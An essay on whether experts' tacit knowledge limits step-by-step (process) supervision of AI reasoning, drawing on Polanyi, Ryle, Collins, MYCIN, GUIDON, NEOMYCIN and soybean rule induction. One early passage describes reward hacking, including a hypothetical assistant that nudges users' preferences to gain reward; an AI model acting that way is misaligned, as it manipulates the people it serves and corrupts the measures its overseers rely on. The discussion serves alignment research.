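# Tacit expertise as a limit on supervising AI reasoning step by step

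## What step-by-step supervision asks of the supervisor

Process supervision trains an AI system by rewarding the individual steps it takes to reach a result. The main alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only the final result. Both are used in reinforcement learning, where developers score a model's outputs and train it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The distinction matters most for language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this writing a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

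Rewarding individual reasoning steps requires a person or system that can tell good steps from bad ones. Almost any adult can do this for school arithmetic, but medicine, law and engineering require skilled people, who often cannot explain how they do their work. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on which of the several abilities involved in "knowing the subject" the supervisor needs.

### One problem, two rewards

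Suppose a model is asked how much Anna pays if she buys five tickets at £6 each, uses a £10 voucher, and splits the remaining cost equally with one friend. The model writes four steps. The table gives the reward under outcome supervision and under two versions of process supervision.

| Step | What the model writes | Outcome | Process, each step judged alone | Process, no credit after the first mistake |
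|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five tickets cost 5 × £6 = £30. | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The voucher leaves £30 − £10 = £20. | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The friend has a £10 voucher too, which leaves £20 − £10 = £10. | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Anna pays £10. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 out of 1 | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

The answer is right, because half of £20 is £10, but the third step wrongly subtracts a second voucher that doesn't exist instead of dividing by two. With a £12 voucher, the same reasoning would give £6, when Anna would owe £9. Outcome supervision still gives this solution full marks, which makes the same error more likely next time.

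The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The process reward is r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where each r is a step label, either assigned by a person or computed, that indicates whether one step is good.

The last column follows a rule from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind comparison of the two approaches on grade-school problems. Annotators looked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. They counted every step before it as correct, and that step and every later one as incorrect. "Anna pays £10" is therefore marked incorrect, although the sentence is true.

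The researchers also give a real example. A man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to work out how many he uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, twelve. The researchers chose this example because its reasoning was bad, but wrong steps behind correct answers were not rare. When they trained a model on final answers alone, raters found at least one wrong step in about 20 percent of the problems it answered correctly, though the raters often disagreed with each other.

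Theorists sometimes define outcome supervision slightly differently. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), the learner sees only the total of the step rewards for a whole attempt. Anna's solution would then lose a point, but the learner would not know at which step. In practice, a check on the final answer is cruder, since it would take no points off her solution.

Because human labels are expensive, developers often train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the first model's trace. Human labelers and reward models both evaluate only the text of the trace. Its faithfulness, meaning whether it matches the process that actually produced the answer, is a separate problem.

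### Why supervise steps at all

In April 2022 Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, gave two reasons for supervising the steps of an AI's reasoning even when its final answers are easy to check.

For many important tasks, nobody can observe the outcome, or not in time. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades takes that long to score, as does much of policy and planning. Outcome data is plentiful for tasks like keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, and Ought worried that AI would get good at those first. People already trust some results without a record of similar ones. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules that made up the plan.

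The other reason is that process supervision leaves no outcome measure to game. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. Every outcome measure is a proxy, and corrupting the measurement may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the work. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction, which could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. Step labels are still scores, though, and a model can learn to produce steps that raters like, which is one of several objections to the proposal.

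Ought's approach requires somebody, or the system itself, to break a long task into short pieces that make sense separately, so that people can demonstrate each piece or give feedback on it. Its worked example is deciding whether to take iron supplements. You clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each one looked at people like you, was a randomised trial, and has a risk of bias low enough for you to accept. Then you discard the studies that fail and combine the rest.

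Some of these questions are easier to delegate than others. Anyone with a definition can check whether a study was a randomised trial, but judging whether the risk of bias is acceptable takes someone who has read a lot of trials, and that person may have trouble writing the threshold down. Uesato and colleagues noted the same difficulty in chip design, where outcome training can use power consumption and chip area as measures, but process training would need detailed expert knowledge of how to lay out a chip.

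Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, describes process-oriented learning as having an expert coach you on the methods that lead to success. It says people can expect to keep understanding the steps AI systems take, because a process "will have to be justified to humans" for them to encourage it. This approach is attractive if the coach can explain the method, but many excellent coaches can't.

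### What skilled people cannot say

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not stated, or cannot state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi argued that we rely on the details of a skill while attending to something else, so a player who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

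Polanyi's examples of recognition bear more closely on supervision than his famous example of the bicycle. A doctor learns to identify a disease at the bedside, and a taxonomist learns to place an insect, in ways that a book could not have taught them. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking about. All of these people could give a verdict without being able to list the features they were using.

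In a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and still plays stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Conversely, a cook may be excellent without ever having considered a general truth about cooking. Ryle said that experts in mathematics or scientific method "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it by working well.

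Neither Ryle nor Polanyi thought skill was beyond description. Ryle held that one can always explain in principle why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he thought written rules were useful for teaching beginners. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but he argued that cyclists could ride before anyone had done such a study, and that learning the separate movements does not by itself give you the knack of combining them.

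So "cannot say" needs splitting up, and the sociologist Harry Collins has done the most to split it. He started from a study of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason". The expert is keeping a secret, or it has not occurred to her that you need telling.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge, which lies in what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. In principle, science could spell it out.
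- **Collective** tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit, as far as we can foresee.

Collins's example of a master baker shows how the kinds of tacit knowledge mix. Machines can take over much of the baking, but it takes collective knowledge to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A supervisor makes this kind of judgement. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes the collective category, objecting that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another, and no collective fact beyond that.

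Collins also points out that all of these kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to someone trying to learn from an expert. An expert who goes quiet in an interview may know something that no one can state, or may never have needed to state it. This matters for knowledge elicitation, which means getting experts to put their knowledge into words or rules, usually by interview. A failed interview shows that the expert did not produce a rule that day, but it doesn't show that no rule exists.

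One recent experiment suggests that outsiders can sometimes learn from experts' work what the experts could not state themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied tutors' replies to pupils' mathematics mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and distilled their approach into three steps. Cho and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write its own guidance after reading novice and expert replies to the same mistakes. They then gave different guidance to separate groups of between 85 and 99 novices. Novices given the guidance drawn from experts' replies scored closer to the experts than novices given the guidance the experts had articulated. The scores rated written replies for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and did not measure whether pupils learned more.

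*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of human preference is missed by written criteria and programs. The study collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, such as which software changes a project accepted and which stories won awards. It compared how well three kinds of model predicted those judgements. The first used only checks that a computer program could run. The second added rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that are checked separately and combined into a score. The third also learned directly from the texts and verdicts. Written criteria and programs together captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 percent in peer review, fiction and humour. Individual mathematics tasks left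 gaps of 8 to 26 percent. The gap tended to widen as more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's collective category.

Spangher and colleagues don't call the gap tacit knowledge because they can only rule out other explanations for it. They also measured whether people accepted, voted for or rewarded a whole text, and didn't measure whether its individual steps were sound. With those reservations, the result looks like a sizeable but partial limit on what people can write down. The model that learned from examples picked up some of what the criteria missed.

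### Four abilities

"Experts cannot say how they do it" concerns one ability. At least four are in play:

1. Doing the task well.
2. Stating how one does it.
3. Recognising a good step when somebody else produces it.
4. Checking that a step is valid, in a way another person could repeat.

Checking whether a step is valid is easy to confuse with recognising whether it is useful. In a mathematical proof, adding seven to both sides of an equation is always valid but may be pointless. A patient student can check the step, but it may take an experienced mathematician to see that it leads nowhere. An expert can also see that an idea is promising well before anyone has verified it.

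A native English speaker says "a big red car", never "a red big car", and notices at once when a colleague gets the order wrong, but he probably can't state the rule. He can't really check his judgment either. If another native speaker heard nothing wrong, he could only say that it sounded wrong to him. His colleague, who learned English from a textbook, may know that size comes before colour and be able to test any phrase against that rule, while still speaking haltingly.

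Process supervision relies directly on recognising and checking. Being able to do the task helps but isn't always necessary. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution, so the annotators didn't have to solve the problem before marking the steps. The supervisor does have to state the standard when others will apply it, for instance in instructions for hired labellers or a rubric for another model. Someone who can only recognise good work can still give a global rating, which is one overall judgement without itemised criteria, or mark each step yes or no.

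### The argument, premise by premise

With the abilities apart, the worry about tacit expertise can be set out as follows.

1. Experts cannot state the procedures by which they do skilled work.
2. If nobody can state the procedure, nobody can state the standard that a good step must meet.
3. **Judging a step requires being able to state the standard.** (This is the premise that the eight cases test.)
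4. So nobody can judge the steps of skilled work. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Process supervision can reward good reasoning only if someone or something can judge the steps.
6. So process supervision cannot reward good reasoning in skilled work. (From 4 and 5.)

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 1 is too strong given what Cho and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues found, though the weaker claim that "experts often cannot state all of it" seems safe. Premise 2 has exceptions, since someone who cannot diagnose anything can still require every factual claim in a diagnosis to be true. Premise 5 is close to a definition. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which people tend to leave unstated.

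The claim that supervisors must be able to explain how they judge looks false if taken literally. Polanyi's witnesses picked out faces without being able to say how. A column in Communications of the ACM notes that computers learned to recognise faces and objects once labelled examples became plentiful, although people could not explain how to do it. The labellers only had to recognise what each example showed, such as a cat.

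Ryle gives a more general reason in his lecture. He describes a pupil who understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see why the conclusion follows, and more statements of the same sort will not help. For Ryle, people show that they know a rule of inference by drawing valid inferences and catching fallacies, not by reciting the rule. Similarly, a supervisor with a written standard has to judge whether a particular step meets it, and if every such judgement needed a further written standard, she could never begin.

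Anthropic's requirement that processes be justified to humans does not support premise 3 either, because the model could supply the justification and the human would only have to recognise whether it was good.

A weaker version of the premise is much harder to dismiss. It holds that people who cannot state their standard judge steps too unreliably for anyone to train on the results. Two experts who disagree about a step cannot settle the disagreement if neither can say what she is looking for. A judge who goes by feel may also reward steps that merely resemble good ones, and training would then push a model towards producing such steps. The difficulty is easy to miss in arithmetic because errors there are fairly unambiguous. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a paper on data for detecting flawed reasoning, leaves open whether process supervision that works in mathematics will carry over to medicine,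 law or biology.

Evidence against this weaker premise comes from cases where people who could not write the standard down still judged steps consistently, and a student or a model learned to do better from their judgements. Cases where such judges contradicted one another, or approved steps that only looked right, support it.

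## GUIDON: judging medical students by rules taken from experts

GUIDON was an early attempt to have a computer supervise reasoning step by step. William Clancey, a graduate student at Stanford, had a working version in 1979. The program tutored medical students, following each one through a diagnosis and commenting along the way. It judged their reasoning against about 450 rules that Clancey's colleagues had drawn from infectious-disease physicians for an earlier program, MYCIN. MYCIN's advice was about as good as a specialist's, but its rules turned out to be a poor standard for judging how a student reached an answer.

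### MYCIN's rules and how well they worked

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice from knowledge its makers have written down. Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Building the rules took four years of work with physicians, according to Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (1979).

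Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1979), in *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis*, print rule 507 as a typical example. Slightly reworded, it has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The stained culture showed no organisms.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient has no head injury.
5. The patient is between 15 and 55 years old.

If all five hold, the cause might be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.75) or *Neisseria meningitidis* (0.74). The numbers are certainty factors, which record how sure the rule's author was of each conclusion on a scale from −1 to 1. They are not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to one.

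MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To find the organism, it tried every rule that drew a conclusion about organisms. Rule 507 applied only if the patient had meningitis, so the program first tried every rule about the kind of infection, and those rules had conditions of their own. When it needed a fact that only the doctor could supply, such as the patient's age, it prompted the doctor for it.

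*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. The program, five Stanford infectious-disease faculty, a fellow, a resident and a student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

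| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most specialists accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty, average | 55.5% (range 42.5–62.5%) | 4.4 | 0 or 1 each |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample, so it is fair to say that MYCIN did as well as the faculty, but not that it did better. The eight specialists also disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the specialists prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

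These evaluations tested only MYCIN's prescriptions, not the reasoning that led to them. In the terms of process and outcome supervision, its rules had passed an outcome test. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the project's own account, acknowledges that MYCIN was not designed to simulate human problem solving.

### Following a student's diagnosis

GUIDON described a patient in outline and left the student to ask for further facts, propose diagnoses and request help. Every fact the student received also went into MYCIN's rules, so GUIDON always had a record of what MYCIN would conclude from the same evidence. A separate set of about 200 rules governed teaching decisions, such as when to quiz the student and when to let an answer pass. GUIDON could comment on a half-finished diagnosis that nobody had anticipated, whereas earlier medical tutoring programs could usually respond to a mistake only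 if the lesson's writer had foreseen it.

GUIDON also checked the reasoning behind correct answers. In one session a student correctly called an infection bacterial, which would have earned full credit under outcome supervision. Nothing earlier in the session showed that the student knew why, so GUIDON asked for the supporting facts. The student first named a white-cell measurement from the blood, which was irrelevant, and then the same measurement from the spinal fluid, along with the fluid's glucose and protein. GUIDON accepted the three spinal-fluid findings, listed three more facts that the student should have mentioned, and asked what ruled out a virus.

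Students rarely stated every step of their reasoning, so GUIDON had to infer some of them. One student suggested three organisms for a burned patient, including *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN's rules linked *Pseudomonas* to three findings: the burn, a low white-cell count, and a hospital-acquired infection. The last two also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had left out. GUIDON inferred that the student was probably relying on the burn alone and chose its next questions accordingly.

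The learner here was a person and the feedback was a comment, where a language model would get a reward.

### A reasonable step marked wrong

*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a case in which the method failed. A student suggested *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. This surprised Clancey, because rule 507 links the two.

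MYCIN had not applied rule 507 because it had not yet determined whether all of the rule's other conditions were met. GUIDON therefore had no conclusion from MYCIN to compare against and would have rejected whatever reason the student gave next.

GUIDON also could not single out age as the condition that pointed to *Neisseria*. Age plays a different part in other rules. One rule suggests *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, but being over 17 is not evidence of *Diplococcus*. The age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

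Clancey thought the student had probably suspected meningitis from a few early signs and moved straight on to the organisms common at that age, which he considered reasonable. MYCIN would get to organisms only after establishing that there was an infection, that it was meningitis and that it was bacterial. Training a model with GUIDON's verdicts as step labels would have penalised it for forming a hypothesis early, which is what experienced doctors do.

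### The reason behind a rule

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, went back through MYCIN's rules to find out what they lacked. One missing item was the reason a rule is correct. His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. He had puzzled over it since 1975, when he knew what all its words meant and still could not see why it was right. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

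1. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth.
2. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
3. People do not want discoloured teeth.
4. So the doctor should choose another drug.

MYCIN contained only the child's age and the ban on tetracycline, not the reason for the ban, which is that the drug stains children's teeth. The rule is enough to prescribe well in ordinary cases, but a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection could kill the child, treating the infection is worth staining the teeth. A supervisor with only the rule would mark that prescription as a mistake.

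Asking the experts for their reasons did not always help. Clancey found that physicians who believed and followed a rule "very often can't explain why the rules are correct", and that others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they used in practice. He thought they did not need those steps, since the link between tetracycline and teeth is the same for every young patient.

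Explanations also have no obvious stopping point. Asking how tetracycline binds to bone soon leads to a discussion of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied well before that, once the explanation reaches something familiar, such as a drug having an unpleasant side effect. A supervisor needs much less than the full explanation, only enough to recognise an exception to the rule.

### A plan hidden in the order of the conditions

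Diagnostic strategy was also missing. This is the plan that determines which possibility a doctor considers next and which question she asks. The rules contained some of it, but in a form that GUIDON could not use, as the rule about alcoholism shows.

| Condition, in order | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection is meningitis. | Makes the program settle the kind of infection first |
| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available. | Limits the rule to cases without laboratory evidence of an organism |
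| 3. The meningitis is bacterial. | Makes the program settle the type of meningitis before the organism |
| 4. The patient is over 17. | Prevents a silly question about a child |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic. | Supplies the actual evidence for *Diplococcus* or *E. coli* |

MYCIN checked a rule's conditions from top to bottom and investigated each one as it came to it, so their order mattered, even though in logic "A and B" means the same as "B and A". The physicians and programmers who wrote the rules had therefore built in a plan, from the general to the specific, without recording that it was a plan. The program did not distinguish the one condition that was evidence from the four that guided the investigation.

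The order of the rules themselves, by contrast, was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, which bears on *Diplococcus*, then about three unrelated matters, and then returned to *Diplococcus* to ask whether the patient had lost his spleen. A student who asked the two *Diplococcus* questions together would have been more orderly than MYCIN, whose rules were used to judge students.

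This hardly affected MYCIN's advice. The program eventually tried every relevant rule, so a haphazard series of questions could lead to the same prescription as a sensible one. A rule could be vague, or mix evidence with bookkeeping, as long as it led to the right conclusion.

MYCIN's rules determined what follows once all the facts are in, but to judge a student's path, GUIDON had to assess whether an idea was worth considering while many facts were still missing. It also had to accept sensible routes other than MYCIN's. Clancey and his co-authors recognized this limit in 1979. A student might reach the right conclusion by thinking of the patient as "an infant" or "an adolescent", while MYCIN had only an age in years. The annotators in Uesato and colleagues' study of school arithmetic also worked from a reference solution, but a person who understands arithmetic can see that a different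 method is also correct.

### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger then tried to write down the missing strategy. Much of it came from Tim Beckett, a doctor known at Stanford as a good teacher. They recorded interviews with him and classes in which one student examined another who played a patient. When the first student asked whether gargling helped a sore throat, Beckett interrupted and advised starting with a few general questions instead of "zeroing in". He warned students against "leaving out the important things on top". Clancey noticed that advice like this barely mentioned medicine, so it could be written separately from the medical facts.

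*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) describes the program that resulted. It kept its knowledge about diseases separate from its rules for searching that knowledge, which the paper calls metarules. One metarule is roughly that if two diseases under consideration differ in some feature of how they develop, the program should ask a question that separates them. In a test case, a four-year-old boy had double vision and a headache, and the program had identified chronic meningitis and a brain abscess as possibilities. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess sits in one place. The metarule led the program to ask whether the boy's neurological signs pointed to one place.

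NEOMYCIN could also form a hypothesis early, such as meningitis from a stiff neck and a headache, without first proving that there was an infection. GUIDON's student had done something similar with the 34-year-old.

In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN's results were comparable to MYCIN's, and it asked fewer questions. By 1986 it had 75 metarules, grouped into 29 tasks. To develop them, the team spent many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, finding out what each condition was for. Clancey and Letsinger found that the hardest part of the design was extracting a strategy from records of experts solving cases.

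It is less clear that the new program judged students better. A companion program, ODYSSEUS, used NEOMYCIN's strategy to work out why a student had asked each question. For one question about fever, it found three reasons that fitted equally well. In 1986 Clancey's group was still testing ODYSSEUS on simulated students. The argument that explicit strategy improves supervision therefore rests on the design, which does address GUIDON's mistakes, and not on results with real students.

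### Was the knowledge only unstated?

Beckett could state his strategy and taught it in class, but MYCIN lacked it because nobody had thought to ask for it. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge. Clancey also studied Beckett's best student and found him following the procedure Beckett taught, so the stated version was at least usable.

But Beckett was unusually articulate, and not everything in NEOMYCIN came from what doctors said about themselves. Clancey did not claim that doctors consciously follow the metarules. Physicians may never have noticed some of their own patterns, such as looking for the preconditions of a disease before its effects. In those cases an outsider wrote the rule after studying what experts did, much as GPT-4o wrote guidance from tutors' replies in the experiment by Cho and colleagues.

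Writing the strategy down still left some of the reasoning implicit. The order in which NEOMYCIN's metarules ran mattered, and in places the program again did not include the reason for that order. "There is apparently no end to this criticism," Clancey wrote in 1986. His remark resembles Ryle's point that even with a rule for applying rules, you still need to know how to apply that rule.

By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt that the rules simply recorded what experts already knew. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows". In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he suggests a more accurate label: "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He and his colleagues had thought knowledge was stored in experts' heads, and that engineers wrote it down without adding anything and passed it on to students. He now thought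 that they had been building models of medical practice together with the physicians, and inventing new concepts as they went. If that is right, no one ever had a complete set of rules in their head for the interviews to miss.

Clancey's later view also changes what a student should learn. A student learning NEOMYCIN's classification of diseases, for example, also needs to know who uses it, what it glosses over, how doctors settle disagreements about it and when it misleads. Clancey wrote that if he could start again, he would have medical students look for real cases where MYCIN failed and explain why.

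According to the notes, making a standard more explicit can also make it more brittle. Suppose a doctor follows the maxim "ask general questions first". You could replace it with the exact conditions under which it helps, such as when she is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need to know whether she is in a hurry and how rare each finding is, and it would miss any situation nobody listed where the maxim would have helped.

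I think the first and third parts of this history fit together better than Clancey's change of mind suggests. 

Whether the team recorded a strategy Beckett already had or built one with his help, it ended up with a written standard that allowed for early hypotheses, unlike the original rules.

### How much experts leave out

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford research group that MYCIN belonged to, used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into programs. The MYCIN team produced 450 rules in four years, about two a week, and later needed many more hours to work out what those rules meant. Some researchers responded to the bottleneck by having programs learn rules from examples of experts' decisions, while others tried to interview experts better.

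Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, took the second approach with surgeons. He used cognitive task analysis, a form of knowledge elicitation in which the interviewer goes through a task in detail and presses the expert on each decision, the alternatives and the signs that would favour one over another. This produces a fuller list of steps than an ordinary description does, so researchers can use it to estimate what the ordinary description leaves out.

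Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the femoral artery. Four described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. An eleventh surgeon approved the protocol from that interview. The four who worked from memory left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps.

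For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan, Yates, Clark and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. They compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps drawn from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers omitted 51 percent of the 27 actions, 71 percent of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 73 percent of the five decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time. In the interviews, the experts described 44 percent of the steps without prompting and 66 percent with it.

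These studies are small, and with only five decisions on the list, one more or fewer changes the percentage a lot. A more important limitation is that the list includes only steps that some surgeon managed to state under questioning. The omissions are therefore steps that experts can state but leave out, and the figures don't include any step that no surgeon could put into words. Even so, a training manual or a set of instructions for labellers based on one expert's unprompted account would probably lack many of the decisions. Neither study tested whether a surgeon who forgot to mention a step would notice when a trainee skipped it.

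## Learning the standard from what experts decide

The other response to the bottleneck is rule induction, in which a program works out rules from experts' decisions. If it works, others can recover an expert's standard from her decisions even if she can't state it. The best-known early trial, at the University of Illinois, dealt with soybean diseases. The tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues at the University of Minnesota did something similar with a language model.

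### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at Illinois, worked with plant pathologists on PLANT/ds, an expert system meant to help farmers diagnose diseased soybeans. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes how they built it. The team chose 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves, each with a short list of possible values. They picked descriptors that a grower could fill in without a microscope or any training in plant pathology.

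The team then made two sets of rules. For the first, pathologists described how they diagnose each disease, and the team turned their descriptions into formal rules. For the second, a program took a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed and searched for combinations of descriptor values that identified each disease. The team ran both sets on 340 cases.

| | Rules the pathologists stated | Rules induced from their diagnoses |
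|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered per case | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The stated rules put the right disease first in about 244 cases and the induced rules in about 332. But the stated rules seldom left the right disease off the list. Most of their errors came from ranking another disease above it, so the pathologists seem to have named most of the relevant signs. The rules did a poor job of weighting signs that pointed to different diseases.

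### How a stated rule gets its score

The published example is a diseased plant in August with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. The leaves have spots without yellow halos and are dropping early, but the stem looks normal. The disease affects whole fields, and rainfall and temperature are normal.

Each stated rule has important conditions and confirmatory ones. A condition scores 1 if the plant meets it and 0 if not, with values in between for some near misses, such as a slightly unusual month. The program averages each group and combines the averages:

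score = 0.8 × (average of important conditions) + 0.2 × (average of confirmatory conditions)

Powdery mildew has three important conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on their upper surface. The plant meets all three. Of the two confirmatory conditions, it meets the one about temperature but not the one about low rainfall. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

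The rule for downy mildew has eight important conditions, and the plant fails only one of them, which is that the mildew should be on the *lower* surface. It also shows one of the two confirmatory signs, early leaf drop. The published score is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. (The 0.86 is six sevenths, although the rule lists eight conditions. Counting all eight would give 0.80 and the same diagnosis.)

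The program dropped any disease that scored below 0.65 and offered every remaining disease within 0.2 of the highest score. Here it would diagnose powdery mildew, with downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, downy mildew would get 0.9, and powdery mildew would fall to 0.64 and drop out.

Michalski and colleagues also stated the downy mildew rule in words, saying that if any important sign is missing, the plant probably has something else. The formula is much more lenient, because one missing sign out of seven or eight lowers the score by only about a tenth of a point. The team had assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and had chosen the averaging and the cut-off of 0.65 because they worked best in trials. So the stated rules may have performed poorly partly because of how they were translated into numbers, and not because of anything the pathologists could not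 say.

### Problems with the comparison

The induction program had a good deal of help from experts. Choosing which 41 things to record about a field of soybeans takes expertise, which the experts were able to put into words. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the program also started with other knowledge from experts. In their view, the experiment compared stated knowledge alone with stated knowledge plus learning.

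Some of the stated rules may also have been wrong. In 1990 Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, began to check their scores using cases from a public machine-learning data archive. Bloedorn's *Soybean data explanation* (1992), an email to the archive, includes her notes and letters. She could not reproduce the published results by hand, even for a simple rule like the one for brown stem rot. In her data, 144 plants had normal stems but had fallen over, and 39 had a canker colour recorded but no canker. She contacted Michalski and received another file, but that wasn't the original data either.

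Edwards found problems in two expert rules:

- The rule for Rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall. All ten cases in her data had above-normal rainfall, and in the second file only one case of 17 had below-normal rainfall.
- The rule for Phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. Her two files disagreed about which was right.

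A "less than" sign that should have been a "greater than" sign is a slip rather than an example of tacit knowledge. These two diseases accounted for 20 of the 340 cases, so getting all of them wrong would lower the score by about six percentage points, while the gap between the two sets of rules was nearly 26. The bad rules could have lowered the score further if they also ranked the wrong disease first in other cases. Edwards suspected that she did not have the data Michalski had used, so her failure to match his scores doesn't show that his scores were wrong.

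Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an earlier run of the experiment with 376 test cases. The induced rules got all but one right, and the pathologist Barry Jacobsen's rules got 83 percent. Jacobsen then revised his rules with the computer's help and raised their score to 93 percent. This closed more than half the gap, so he could state much of the knowledge his first rules lacked. He couldn't close the rest, and he adopted the program's rules as his own reference material.

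Ben-David and Mandel ran a cleaner comparison, with no expert knowledge built into the learning programs, but their subjects were business students, not experts. The students graded about 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by marks for four qualities such as teaching method and attitude to students. They then wrote if-then rules describing how they had graded. Only 14 of the 39 students finished a set of rules they were satisfied with. For each of the 14, the researchers trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights) on 70 percent of the student's grades and had it predict the rest.

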